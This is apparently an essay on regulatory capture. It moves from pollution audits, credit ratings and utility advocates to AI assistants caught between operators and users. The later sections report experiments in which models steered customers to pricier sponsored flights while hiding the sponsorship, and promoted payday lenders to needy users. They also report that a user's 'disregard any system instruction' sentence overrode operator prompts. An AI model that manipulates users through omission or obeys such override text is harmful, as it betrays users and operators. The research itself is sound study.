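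The system's rules barred audit firms from auditing a plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the Board to strike off auditors who filed false reports. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000. At those prices, auditors are very unlikely to have taken all the measurements they reported.

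The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half of them moved to a new system, which worked as follows:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of a payment from the plant.
- Technicians from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks.
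- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some of the plants still under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants met the limit for airborne particles, and 73 percent of the reported readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. The back-checks found only 19 percent of plants in that range and 59 percent over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limits.

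The large number of readings just under the limit can't be explained by a captured regulator having set the limit where plants could barely meet it, because the back-checks would then have clustered there too.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new one. The improvement therefore did not depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Some cheating continued. Auditors under the new system still reported 39 percent of particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the back-checks.

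About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. Part of this difference comes from a few very dirty plants under the old system, and capping the top 1 percent of readings roughly halves it. The share of readings within the limits hardly rose, because the reductions came from the worst polluters, which were the most likely to be punished if auditors reported honestly. The Board threatened to close a plant or ordered its power cut off in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 percent where it was over ten times the limit.

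Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the system cost about $1,300 a plant and produced benefits of $7,300. They tested the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that they helped, but the researchers did not randomize the timing. The changes probably also depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher pay without reporting more accurately, and back-checks alone would leave plants free to shop for a lenient auditor.

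Gujarat's pollution auditors earned a bonus when their readings matched a back-check, a second measurement at the same plant. The bonus resembles the reward in Laffont and Tirole's collusion-proof scheme, but because it depended on accuracy, auditors had no reason to exaggerate a plant's pollution.

A plant that can no longer choose its auditor could still try to win over the back-checkers, and Duflo and colleagues warn that this might happen over a period longer than two years. In a permanent system, industry would also have reason to lobby whoever assigned the auditors and ran the pool. Accurate audits are useful only if the regulator acts on them. Before the experiment, the Board distrusted the audits so much that it reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry then asked the High Court to abolish the audit requirement, arguing that the Board was not following up on the reports.

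### Credit ratings that the issuer pays for

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay, and regulators in many countries rely on their ratings. The company or bank that issues a bond usually chooses the agency and pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of this conflict of interest. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of collateralized debt obligations, which are securities backed by pools of debt. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings, and the difference between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave the same companies. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

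Neither study is an experiment, but both patterns are what one would expect if agencies favoured their customers. Reforms have mostly left the basic arrangement in place. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree to charge for ratings up front, which makes it harder for an issuer to pay only for a rating it likes. The Dodd-Frank financial reform law later restricted what other services agencies could sell to the firms they rated. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors or raters in any market.

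Gujarat's system would be harder to apply to bond ratings. A technician can measure the same chimney again ten days later, but a default may take years to happen, and a careful rating can turn out wrong through bad luck, so a back-check would have to be a second opinion. Learning a company's finances also takes time, so Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex work such as financial audits. Charging investors instead of issuers removes the issuer's leverage, but it brings back Olson's free-rider problem, because an investor who learns the rating from somebody else doesn't need to pay for it.

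### Public advocates for electricity customers

Better audits help a group only if it has someone to use them. A proxy advocate is a funded body that speaks for a diffuse group before a regulator, and the best-studied examples represent American electricity customers. State public utility commissions regulate electricity companies and periodically review how much profit each may earn and how to divide its costs among households and businesses. *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013) reports that 33 states have created public advocates since the early 1970s. An average office in 2009 had 10 to 15 staff and a budget of $1 million to $2 million.

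The advocate has a right to see everything the utility files, call its own witnesses and appeal to the courts. In 2006, for example, the Illinois utility Commonwealth Edison asked for an 11 percent return on equity, the rate of profit on shareholders' money. The Citizens Utility Board, which represents Illinois consumers, hired an expert who used a different method to argue for a much lower return. The commission allowed 10.045 percent, slightly below the 10.19 percent its staff had recommended.

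Fremeth and colleagues studied 1,349 reviews of electricity rates between 1980 and 2007. They found that:

- Commissions allowed returns about 0.45 percentage points lower in states with an advocate, when the average return was 13.5 percent. For the average utility in 2007 this meant $7.9 million less operating income a year, several times an advocate's typical budget. It would save a household about $6 a year.
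- Utilities were 14 percentage points less likely to have a review in any given year. Utilities start most reviews in order to raise their rates, so they appear to put off asking when an advocate is waiting for them.
- Household rates were lower relative to business rates, which saved the average household about $42 a year. This estimate rests on only three states that created advocates after 1990.

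If the last estimate is right, most of what households gained came from other customers rather than from the utilities. Elected politicians appoint most of the advocates, and this may lead advocates to favor households, which have more voters than industrial customers do. Shifting costs to businesses is not obviously in the public interest, especially if they pass those costs on in their prices.

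### Why legislators create advocates

The main doubt about these results is that states did not create advocates at random. Holburn and Vanden Bergh (2006), in *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions*, studied 46 states from 1970 to 1995 and found that a state was more likely to create one when fuel costs rose, when neighbouring states had already done so, and when Democrats controlled the governorship and both houses of the legislature.

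Democrats were most likely to create an advocate when they expected to lose power. Holburn and Vanden Bergh measured a party's prospects by how long it had held office and how large its majorities had been. They estimated that a Democratic government with the weakest prospects had a 20 percent chance of creating an advocate in a given year, compared with less than 1 percent for one with the strongest. A party that expects to stay in power can pressure the commission itself and adjust its demands later, while one that expects to lose would prefer an office that its opponents will find hard to abolish. Fremeth and colleagues knew of no state that had abolished its advocate.

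This pattern appeared for advocates that represented only households, or households and commercial customers, but not for those that also represented industry. A large industrial sector clearly raised the chance of an advocate for all customers but had no clear effect on the chance of one that excluded industry. Industrial customers seem to have obtained representation because they were strong, and households because politicians wanted to protect weaker supporters.

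If a state creates an advocate after a jump in fuel costs, its voters may be angry and its commission nervous, so the commission might have become tougher even without the advocate. Fremeth and colleagues try to account for this in two ways. They compare each state with itself over time, and they use the presence of a general ombudsman for complaints about government to predict which states have utility advocates. The second method gives a larger effect on allowed returns, 0.83 percentage points. But it works only if states with an ombudsman don't favour consumers in other ways, which is hard to establish. The evidence that advocates lower utilities' profits is good, but much weaker than evidence from a randomized experiment would be.

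### How an advocate can be weakened

A utility that dislikes an advocate can lobby whoever appoints its head or sets its budget. Governors appoint the head in 15 states and attorneys general in seven. Funding may come from the state budget or from a fee on utility bills, and City Energy Project (2022) lists philanthropy and membership dues among the sources for nonprofit advocates. A fee on bills probably offers more protection than a budget that legislators vote on each year, though legislators could also repeal the fee.

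An advocate can also drift toward the best-organized customers. Ivey Business School's *Consumer Advocacy in Ontario's Energy Sector* (2016) reported that large industrial and commercial users dominated consumer representation before Ontario's energy regulator. An advocate can also be spread too thin. Advocates told Katz and Schneider (2023) that their work now depends on working groups, task forces, legislative hearings and press conferences as well as formal rate cases. A utility can staff all of these more easily than an office of a dozen people can.

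*Virtuous Capture* argues that when industry blocks a worthwhile regulation, legislators should create or strengthen businesses that would profit from it. These businesses will later lobby for the regulation with their own money. The article credits this process with regulation on climate change, air bags and toxic waste. The danger is that the businesses will keep lobbying for the regulation after it stops being useful, as sugar growers might.

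### Giving a third party the regulator's powers

In *Tripartism* (1991), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite go further than most supporters of public advocates. They propose giving a public-interest group access to the regulator's information, a seat in the regulator's negotiations with the firm, and the power to take the firm to court if the regulator won't.

The argument starts with a game in which a firm can comply or evade, and a regulator can be flexible or enforce every rule to the letter. If they meet only once, each is tempted to exploit the other, because evasion saves the firm money and strict enforcement protects the regulator against evasion. They end up with evasion and expensive legal battles, although both would have preferred compliance and flexibility. If they deal with each other for years, the regulator can stay flexible as long as the firm complies and punish it when it doesn't.

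Long relationships also make it easier for regulators and firms to trade favours. The usual protections, such as rotating officials, limiting their discretion or having one agency cover several industries, make both capture and cooperation harder. Ayres and Braithwaite bring in the third party so that the regulator and the firm can keep a close relationship without being able to hide a corrupt deal.

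Suppose evading a rule would save a firm $10 million, and the regulator would overlook the evasion in return for favours that cost the firm $2 million. The firm would gain $8 million. If a public-interest group has the same information and can sue, the firm must also buy the group's silence. If that would cost $9 million, the firm would lose $1 million by making the deal.

A public interest group that monitors a regulator can also be captured. Suppose a firm would save $10 million by capturing the regulator, which would cost it $2 million. If the group's leaders would settle for $3 million, the firm still gains $5 million. The public may then be worse off than it was without the group, because it thinks somebody is watching. Ayres and Braithwaite propose letting rival groups compete for the role, so that one group can expose another that has been bought off. If four groups had the information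 and each wanted $3 million, the firm would have to spend $14 million to save $10 million. This works less well if the groups depend on the same donors. A group can also be too aggressive, since a firm has little reason to cooperate if the group will sue it regardless.

Ayres and Braithwaite conclude that some capture is desirable. A regulator might, for example, ignore a pointless paperwork rule at a firm that spends the savings on better safety equipment. Carpenter and Moss wouldn't call this capture, because the public gains from it.

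*Self-interest and responsive regulation* objects that Ayres and Braithwaite don't take interest groups' subtler forms of influence seriously enough, and doubts that their proposals would do much for the general welfare. The objection has some force, because a firm might win over a group by funding its research or working with it for years, and rival groups might not notice. Braithwaite maintains that regulation without a third party "will be captured and corrupted by money power", but the game cannot show how often this prediction comes true.

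The record of utility advocates is probably the closest real test of the proposal. These advocates can see the evidence, negotiate with utilities and go to court, and their apparent success suggests that these powers help. But an advocate with a public budget doesn't have to compete with rivals for its role, so the record provides little evidence on whether such competition would deal with a captured group, as the proposal intends.

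### Electing the regulators

Voters elect utility commissioners in some states, and politicians appoint them in others. The economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate give a reason to expect elected commissioners to be friendlier to consumers. Voters weigh many issues when choosing a governor, so a governor can appoint commissioners who suit the utilities and lose few votes. In a separate election for commissioner, utility regulation is the main issue.

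Most available comparisons suggest that elected commissioners are less generous to utilities. *Interest Group Representation in Administrative Institutions* finds that commissions tend to grant lower returns in states that elect commissioners, and that utilities there postpone rate reviews. In one of the models that Fremeth and colleagues estimate, allowed returns are about 2.6 percentage points lower with elected commissioners, a far larger difference than with consumer advocates. But they included election only as a control, and because they compare each state with itself over time, the figure depends on states that changed how they chose commissioners during the period. Holburn and Vanden Bergh describe the evidence on final prices as mixed.

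A return that is too low can also hurt customers. Investors will not pay for new power lines, and the customers who benefit at the next election may have worse service ten years later. Elections give utilities another way to capture regulators, because candidates need campaign money and utilities have more reason than most people to provide it.

### Publicity and expertise

Lobbying registers require lobbyists to disclose whom they work for, and some also require details of their spending or contacts. This makes secret access harder and gives researchers data. Economists, for example, have used the reports filed in Washington to estimate how much income a lobbyist who once worked for a senator loses when that senator leaves office. But a household with $10 at stake will not read a register, so disclosure has the most effect when journalists, rival firms or paid advocates read the filings.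 Registers also reveal less about conversations that the law doesn't count as lobbying, such as the advice a former official privately gives a company.

The press can make a neglected issue matter to voters. Moss and Carpenter describe a study by Dyck, Moss and Zingales that found lawmakers in the early twentieth century were more likely to depart from their usual voting patterns after a magazine exposé on the issue being voted on. In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law on toxic waste over the chemical industry's vehement objections, after national coverage of contamination at Love Canal in New York. Editors may choose subjects that already worry people, so the timing doesn't prove that the coverage changed the votes. Public attention also fades, and mine regulators seem to become tougher mainly after a well-publicized disaster.

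An agency can partly protect itself from capture by employing its own experts. Moss and Carpenter summarize Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's comparison of three federal public health agencies with the bureau that regulates gun dealers. The health agencies had more scientific expertise and more independence from the industries they oversaw. The comparison is plausible but covers only four agencies, which differ in many other ways, including the politics of guns. Kwak also suggests outside academic boards and "devil's advocates" within agencies to argue against the prevailing view. Academics are an imperfect safeguard, because an industry can influence a whole profession through the work it pays for.

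### Review by courts and a central office

Courts can overturn an agency decision that has no good basis in the evidence. In Moss and Carpenter's book, Elizabeth Magill argues for expanding this kind of review, partly because federal judges have lifetime tenure and are harder to influence than regulators. But courts act only after the agency has decided, and only if someone with the legal right to sue is willing to pay for the case.

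Judicial review can strengthen either side. It is partly why agencies give so much attention to industry's detailed comments. But Fremeth and colleagues also use it to explain the influence of consumer advocates, whose evidence a commission cannot ignore without risking an appeal. They note that British advocates also have substantial resources, but regulators there are less obliged to address their evidence. Judicial review therefore seems most useful to the public when someone also pays to put the public's evidence on the record.

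In the United States, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews important draft rules and the agencies' estimates of their costs and benefits. Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz, also in Moss and Carpenter's book, argue that the office is hard to capture because it deals with every industry, so no single one can dominate it. The argument is reasonable, but Haeder and Yackee's finding that lobbying there tends to favour business counts against it. An office that no single industry controls could still favour business in general, because businesses in different industries often want fewer and cheaper rules.

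Reviewing draft rules also can't correct an agency's failure to draft one. The American offshore drilling regulator had no rule on how to carry out the pressure test that the Deepwater Horizon crew misread, so there was no draft to review. Livermore and Revesz want the office to review agencies' failures to act as well. That would address the kind of capture that Moss and Carpenter think is now most common, in which firms want less regulation. But the office would have to choose which of the many unwritten rules to consider, and industry would have a strong incentive to influence that choice.

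## AI assistants between the businesses that deploy them and their users

An AI assistant on a travel website stands between customers and a business much as the Civil Aeronautics Board stood between passengers and airlines. The assistant's users are a diffuse public who will probably never meet. The operator, the business that deploys the assistant, is the organized party with access.

An operator influences the assistant through the system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation and that users normally do not see. Airlines had to lobby the Board case by case, but an operator can write one sentence that applies to every customer. The assistant also usually has better information than the user. For example, it may receive a full list of flights and prices, while the customer sees only what the assistant passes on.

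The website also has more at stake than any one customer, but only across many conversations. If an assistant recommends a $1,350 ticket, on which the website earns a 10 percent commission, over a $600 ticket on which it earns nothing, the customer loses $750 and the website gains only $135. But the customer may buy one such ticket a year. A website that has the same conversation 100,000 times stands to gain $13.5 million, so it has ample reason to word the system prompt carefully.

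In other ways the comparison is poor, since passengers could not pick a different regulator, whereas a user who distrusts one assistant can try another. But people leave only if they notice something wrong. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which users often failed to recognize ads in chatbot answers, even when the answers disclosed them.

A model also has no career. An operator can't win it over with the promise of a job, and a bonus for honesty, like the one in Laffont and Tirole's theory, would be pointless. The operator doesn't have to offer the model anything, because the developer has already trained it to follow operators' instructions. (Money can still sway the developer.)

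The most important difference is that operators, unlike the airlines, are entitled to give instructions. It is hard to say how far an operator may go before the assistant is working against the user.

### What operators may tell an assistant to do

AI companies train their models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which gives some instructions priority over others. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the ranks in OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, as root, system, developer and user. The Model Spec calls operators "developers", so an operator outranks a user. Operators cannot override root rules, which OpenAI sets and which mostly forbid serious harms and illegal conduct.

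Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models compares the operator to a fairly trusted employer. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should follow an unexplained restriction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it. Operators may give Claude another name, limit it to certain tasks or have it withhold certain information.

However, operators may not turn Claude against users. Whatever the operator wants, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and point them to emergency services when a life is at risk. It should not deceive them into thinking they are talking to a human or manipulate them against their own interests. It should also refuse to take part in illegal acts against them, including violations of consumer protection law.

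These rules leave plenty of room for argument. An operator can surely have its assistant promote the operator's products, but not lie about a rival's. Recommending a sponsor's much more expensive flight without mentioning the sponsorship falls somewhere in between.

### A sponsored flight to Mumbai

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models from seven families in this situation. In each trial, the system prompt made the model an assistant on a flight booking website and named three randomly chosen airlines as sponsors. The researchers used three versions of the prompt, which asked the model to "prioritize displaying" the sponsors' flights, asked it to "try to guide customers" towards buying them, or told it that company guidelines "recommend that you favour" them. No version ordered the model to recommend a sponsor, and the wording made no significant difference.

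The model then received a customer's request to fly from New York to Mumbai that day and a list of two flights with similar schedules. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $699. Wu and colleagues describe the sponsored flight as almost twice as expensive, but at these prices it cost more than twice as much on average.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. In a second experiment, the customer asked to book the cheaper flight, and Wu and colleagues recorded whether the model brought up the sponsored one anyway and, if so, whether it left out the price or the sponsorship. The ranges below cover richer and poorer customers, and models with and without extra reasoning where the researchers tested both.

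| | Recommended the sponsored flight | Brought it up after the customer had chosen another | Left out its price | Left out the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast (xAI) | 83% | 100% | 0% | 35–38% |
| Qwen 3 Next (Alibaba) | 70% | 31–99% | 0–49% | 61–76% |
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 50% | 81–94% | 0–9% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 37% | 66–93% | 0% | 65–74% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus (Anthropic) | 28% | 56–90% | 0% | 95–100% |

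(For Claude 4.5 Opus, the text of the paper gives lower rates of bringing up the sponsored flight, 28 percent for poorer customers and 50 percent for richer ones.)

Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight's price, duration or stops. The models favoured the sponsor through their recommendations and omissions. This resembles Laffont and Tirole's theory, in which an agency can't invent evidence and can help a firm only by withholding it. Favouring the sponsor does not fully explain the omissions. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the sponsored flight least often of the five models and almost never described it more favourably than the customer's choice, but it was the most likely to leave out the sponsorship.

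Some results are hard to interpret as a balance between two parties' interests. When Wu and colleagues added an instruction to act only in the customer's interest, many models recommended the sponsored flight less often, though most of those still recommended it sometimes. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more often, sometimes more than 90 percent of the time.

### Richer and poorer customers

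On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64 percent of customers who seemed well off and 49 percent of those who seemed poorer. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 2 for Claude 4.5 Opus. The paper's figures for Gemini 3 Pro are inconsistent, but the pair that fits the reported average is 65 percent for richer customers and 8 percent for poorer ones.

These figures partly reflect why the customers were travelling. The richer customers, such as neurosurgeons and senior attorneys, were mostly travelling for pleasure. The poorer ones, such as warehouse workers, were dealing with urgent problems at work or in the family. A model might offer a cheaper flight to someone with a family emergency whatever their income.

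Wu and colleagues separated out the effect of money by stating the customer's wealth, from $400 to $200,000, and the website's commission of 1, 10 or 20 percent. They assumed that the log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight were

*a* + *β*(*c*<sub>n</sub> − *c*<sub>s</sub>)/*w* + *γrc*<sub>s</sub>.

Here *c*<sub>n</sub> and *c*<sub>s</sub> are the prices of the ordinary and sponsored flights, *w* is the customer's wealth, *r* is the commission rate, and *a* is the model's baseline tendency to recommend the sponsor. An extra $750 is 75 percent of the wealth of a customer with $1,000, but less than 0.5 percent for a customer with $200,000. *β* measures how strongly this burden discourages the recommendation, and *γ* measures how strongly the commission encourages it.

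On a common scale, *β* and *γ* were 2.57 and 0.01 for Gemini 3 Pro, and 0.81 and 0.35 for GPT-5.1 with extra reasoning. Most models responded more consistently to the customer's wealth than to the commission. In Stigler's and Peltzman's theories, an industry with more to gain offers officials more support and gets more in return. In this experiment, however, the size of the operator's gain mattered little, and most of its influence came from making the request at all.

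Wu and colleagues found that models often reasoned that a customer who couldn't afford a flight was unlikely to buy it. A good salesman would reason the same way, so the models' response to wealth is weak evidence of concern for the poor. When the customer had only enough money for the cheaper flight, models still recommended the expensive one 21 percent of the time.

### Study aids and payday loans

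Wu and colleagues also tested sponsors outside travel. The system prompt included an instruction to promote certain companies when the model believed this was "necessary for the user's benefit". Some users wanted help with a maths problem, and the sponsors were study services. Every model tried to solve the problem itself, but Grok 4.1 Fast also mentioned a sponsor in 47 percent of its answers, Claude 4.5 Opus in 25 percent, and GPT-5.1 in none.

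In the more worrying version, users were short of money for things such as rent or a sibling's insulin, and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost. Of the ten models tested, nine promoted the lenders at least 60 percent of the time, and Claude 4.5 Opus did so at most 1 percent of the time. The instruction doesn't fully explain this, because it asked for promotion only where the user would benefit. Claude's result also shows that a model can generally follow operators' instructions without promoting a harmful product.

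### A partial replication

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47 percent of the time on average, and the two OpenAI models 53 percent. All ten open-weight models recommended it more often to richer customers, though the difference was statistically significant for only three.

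The exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern. Both teams used GPT-4o to classify at least some of the answers, and Maier and colleagues had two other models classify the same 1,000 open-weight answers. GPT-4o classified 47 percent of them as recommending the sponsored flight, while the other two models put the share at 65 and 71 percent. The estimates of hidden sponsorship varied even more, from 5 to 34 percent of answers.

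The two papers' estimates of GPT-3.5's baseline tendency are probably close only by coincidence, because they seem to use different units. Maier and colleagues report 0.81 in log-odds, a probability of about 69 percent, and say that it nearly matches the 0.86 in the original paper. Wu and colleagues seem to report probabilities, since they give a baseline of zero for Claude 4.5 Opus in a test where it essentially never recommended the sponsor. Log-odds of zero would mean that it did so half the time.

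The two teams' results for GPT-3.5 also differ. In the replication, the model recommended the sponsored flight to 10–15 percent of customers with $500 and to about 90 percent of those with $200,000. In the original study, wealth and commission explained almost none of its choices.

The payday loan result held up better. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o promoted the lenders in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues counted promotions by searching for keywords, so an answer that warned against payday loans would also count. They checked 30 answers by hand and put the overcount below 2 percent, but even finding no errors in 30 answers is compatible with an error rate of nearly 10 percent. The promotion rate would still be very high after correcting for that.

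### Whose instruction wins

The instruction hierarchy doesn't settle the case of the sponsored flight, because it ranks instructions, not interests. A customer who asks for a flight to Mumbai hasn't asked for the cheapest one, so the operator's instruction to favour sponsors doesn't conflict with anything the customer said.

When customers do give an instruction, it can easily override the operator's, even though the operator is supposed to have priority. Maier and colleagues added a sentence to the customer's message telling the model to disregard any system instruction to favour sponsored airlines. The open-weight models' rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 47 percent to about 4 percent. It fell to 1 percent when the customer instead asked for a neutral comparison table and then the cheapest acceptable flight.

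Earlier tests also found that models did not reliably give the operator priority. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models simple conflicting instructions, such as a system prompt that asked for at least ten sentences and a user message that asked for fewer than five. The models followed such instructions 75 to 91 percent of the time when there was no conflict. When there was one, they followed the system prompt only 10 to 46 percent of the time, depending on the model. These models, which included GPT-4o, are now old.

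Zhang and colleagues tested newer models on a harder problem, in which up to 12 ranks of instruction could conflict. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 got only about 40 percent of the tasks right. But the conflicting instructions were all in the same message, so the result doesn't show whether an operator's instructions would prevail over a user's. A single mistake was also enough to fail a task, and a model that followed each instruction 86 percent of the time would follow six in a row only about 40 percent of the time.

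An unreliable hierarchy can harm both operators and users. Users may persuade an assistant to ignore a legitimate restriction, and operators may bypass a protection that the developer meant to keep them from overriding.

An AI agent may favour the business that deploys it without being asked to. Pouryousef and colleagues report that AI agents shopping for a user are normally less likely to choose an item labelled "Sponsored". They cite Wadi and Ma's *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (2026) as finding that this effect weakens when the system prompt names a booking platform as the agent's principal.

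### Test prompts and real products

Researchers wrote the system prompts in the flight and loan experiments, so the results show what models do when an operator asks them to favour a sponsor, but not how often real operators ask. The setting was also artificial, since there were only two flights and the customer hadn't seen either price. Many real booking sites would show a list of fares next to the assistant.

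Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires evidence that the industry meant to shift policy, which was hard to find for the airlines and the Board. A system prompt that tells an assistant to favour sponsors would be strong evidence of intent, but outsiders rarely see the system prompts of real products. Even with the prompt, someone trying to prove capture would have to establish what the assistant owed the customer, and a booking site's assistant may owe less than an independent adviser would.

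Some evidence comes from products in use. Many assistants get information from outside tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol, and whoever runs a tool can insert ads into what it returns. Pouryousef and colleagues found evidence of ads on 579 of 101,363 openly accessible tool servers, or 0.57 percent. Of the 6,499 ads they examined, only 9.3 percent had an explicit sponsored label, and another 42 percent disclosed nothing, not even the advertiser's name.

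So a third party can try to influence an assistant without the operator's help, though such attempts seem to be rare on open servers. The researchers looked only at what the tools sent, so they don't know whether the assistants passed the ads or the labels on to users. They also couldn't examine servers that require a login.

Pouryousef and colleagues know of only one audit of ads in a deployed chatbot. It found that ChatGPT shows ads below the model's answer and separate from its text. This is quite different from using a system prompt to instruct the model to recommend a sponsor. Wu and colleagues recall a well-publicized failure that cost the operator money, in which Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a refund policy that did not exist and the airline eventually had to honour it.

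The experiments are also a weak guide to the assistants people use in late 2026. The large commercial models in Wu and colleagues' study date from 2025 or earlier, and behaviour can change a great deal between versions. In the replication, GPT-3.5 promoted a study service in 58 percent of its maths answers and GPT-4o in only 4 percent, though both promoted payday lenders every time.

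## How revenue steers AI developers

Before any operator writes a system prompt, the developer has decided what the model will be good at. It can train and test the model on only some tasks, fix only some of the faults people complain about, and judge each new version by only a few measures. Income affects all of these choices. Suppose a developer's engineers have one month to spare. They could fix an error in spreadsheet formulas that has led a bank to threaten to cancel a $20 million contract, or they could make the model better at explaining benefit forms to people who use it for free. Improving the explanations might do more good, but the company has a strong financial incentive to fix the spreadsheet error.

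The bank in this example never asked for others to get worse service. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires the favoured group to have pushed for the result, so a developer that shifts toward its paying customers simply because they bring in revenue has not been captured by them.

### Who pays

A subscriber pays for the service she uses, so her interests and the developer's are fairly close. But she will renew if she is satisfied, even if she has been badly advised, and a flat monthly fee gives the developer a reason to limit the computing it uses to serve her.

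Under a business contract, the customer is an employer or operator, and the user may be an employee or a member of the public. A company that buys a coding assistant for its programmers wants much the same thing they do, but an airline that buys a customer-service assistant may want to pay fewer refunds.

An advertiser pays for the user to see an ad, click on it or buy something. The ad helps her if she was looking for that product, but the advertiser has no incentive to tell her that a rival's is better.

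OpenAI has all three kinds of income. It took in $20 billion in 2025, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) gives a figure only for advertising, which had reached an annualized rate of $1 billion by the end of August 2026. Unless total revenue had fallen since 2025, ads made up at most about 5 percent of it. The share was probably much smaller, because revenue had been roughly tripling every year.

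Anthropic has promised to keep ads out of Claude, so subscribers and businesses pay for it. In March 2026, The Decoder's *ChatGPT users research products but won't buy there* described Anthropic as making serious inroads among business customers, but gave no figures. It also reported that about 5 percent of ChatGPT users pay, without naming a source.

Advertising is a small part of OpenAI's income, but each advertiser has far more at stake than each user. OpenAI had about 20,000 advertisers in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*, so the average one was spending at a rate of about $50,000 a year. The same revenue comes to less than $1 for each of its more than a billion weekly users. This resembles the mismatch between sugar growers and consumers, except that advertisers are also rivals. They all want more prominent ads, but a hotel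 chain gains nothing when ChatGPT recommends a competitor's rooms.

### Ads in ChatGPT

In January 2026 OpenAI announced plans to put ads in the free version of ChatGPT and in Go, a low-cost subscription. It began testing them in the United States on February 9. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised that ads would be labeled and visually separate from answers, and would not influence them. OpenAI chose ads based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and past interactions with ads, but said that advertisers would see only totals such as views and clicks. Free users could turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day.

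ChatGPT's annualized ad revenue grew tenfold between March and August, from the $100 million reported in EMARKETER's *OpenAI's $1 billion ad run rate*. By October 21, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the ad system, which covered 89 countries according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, or 83 according to The Information. Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem* cites outside estimates that ads were reaching only 43 percent of eligible users in the United States.

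Other developers have made different choices. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, compared the companies' official statements as of May 2026:

- Google may place ads above, below and in some markets within AI Overviews, the summaries that appear in its search results. Qiu and Mei found no official documentation of ads in its Gemini app.
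- Meta may use people's conversations with its AI to personalize ads on its other apps. It did not disclose any paid placement in the chats themselves.
- xAI had published nothing about ads in Grok that Qiu and Mei could find, which does not show that it had ruled them out.
- Anthropic said that Claude would show no sponsored links beside conversations, let no advertiser influence its answers and make no unsolicited product placements.

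Anthropic's pledge is easier to check than OpenAI's, because anyone can see whether ads appear beside a conversation, but only OpenAI can see whether ads affect its answers. However, Anthropic's pledge doesn't limit the influence of business customers, and the company could withdraw it.

### How ads pay for quality and reduce it

Advertising can also help users, because it pays for service that many of them would not buy. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, model a developer with no competitors that offers a range of plans. Each plan has a quality *q*, an amount of advertising *α* between 0 and 1, and a price *T*. Users differ in how much they value quality, and *θ* runs evenly from 0 for those who value it least to 1 for those who value it most. A user's net benefit is

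*θq*(1 − *δα*) − *T*.

Here *δ* is the fraction of the quality that the maximum amount of advertising destroys. Ads can do this by skewing a recommendation, but also by making users trust the answers less or withhold details that the assistant needs. The developer's ad revenue from each user is

*λqα* + *r*(*α* − *α*²/2).

The first term is ad revenue that rises with the quality of the service, perhaps because a more capable model is better at predicting what the user might buy. The second is what ads earn regardless of quality. Supplying quality costs *q*²/2.

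Without ads, the developer gives useful service only to the half of users who value it most. It could offer the others a cheap plan, but some of its better-paying customers would switch to it. Ads change this calculation by making the others worth serving even if they pay very little. Users in the lower half get the maximum amount of advertising and a quality of

*q* = (2*θ* − 1)(1 − *δ*) + *λ*,

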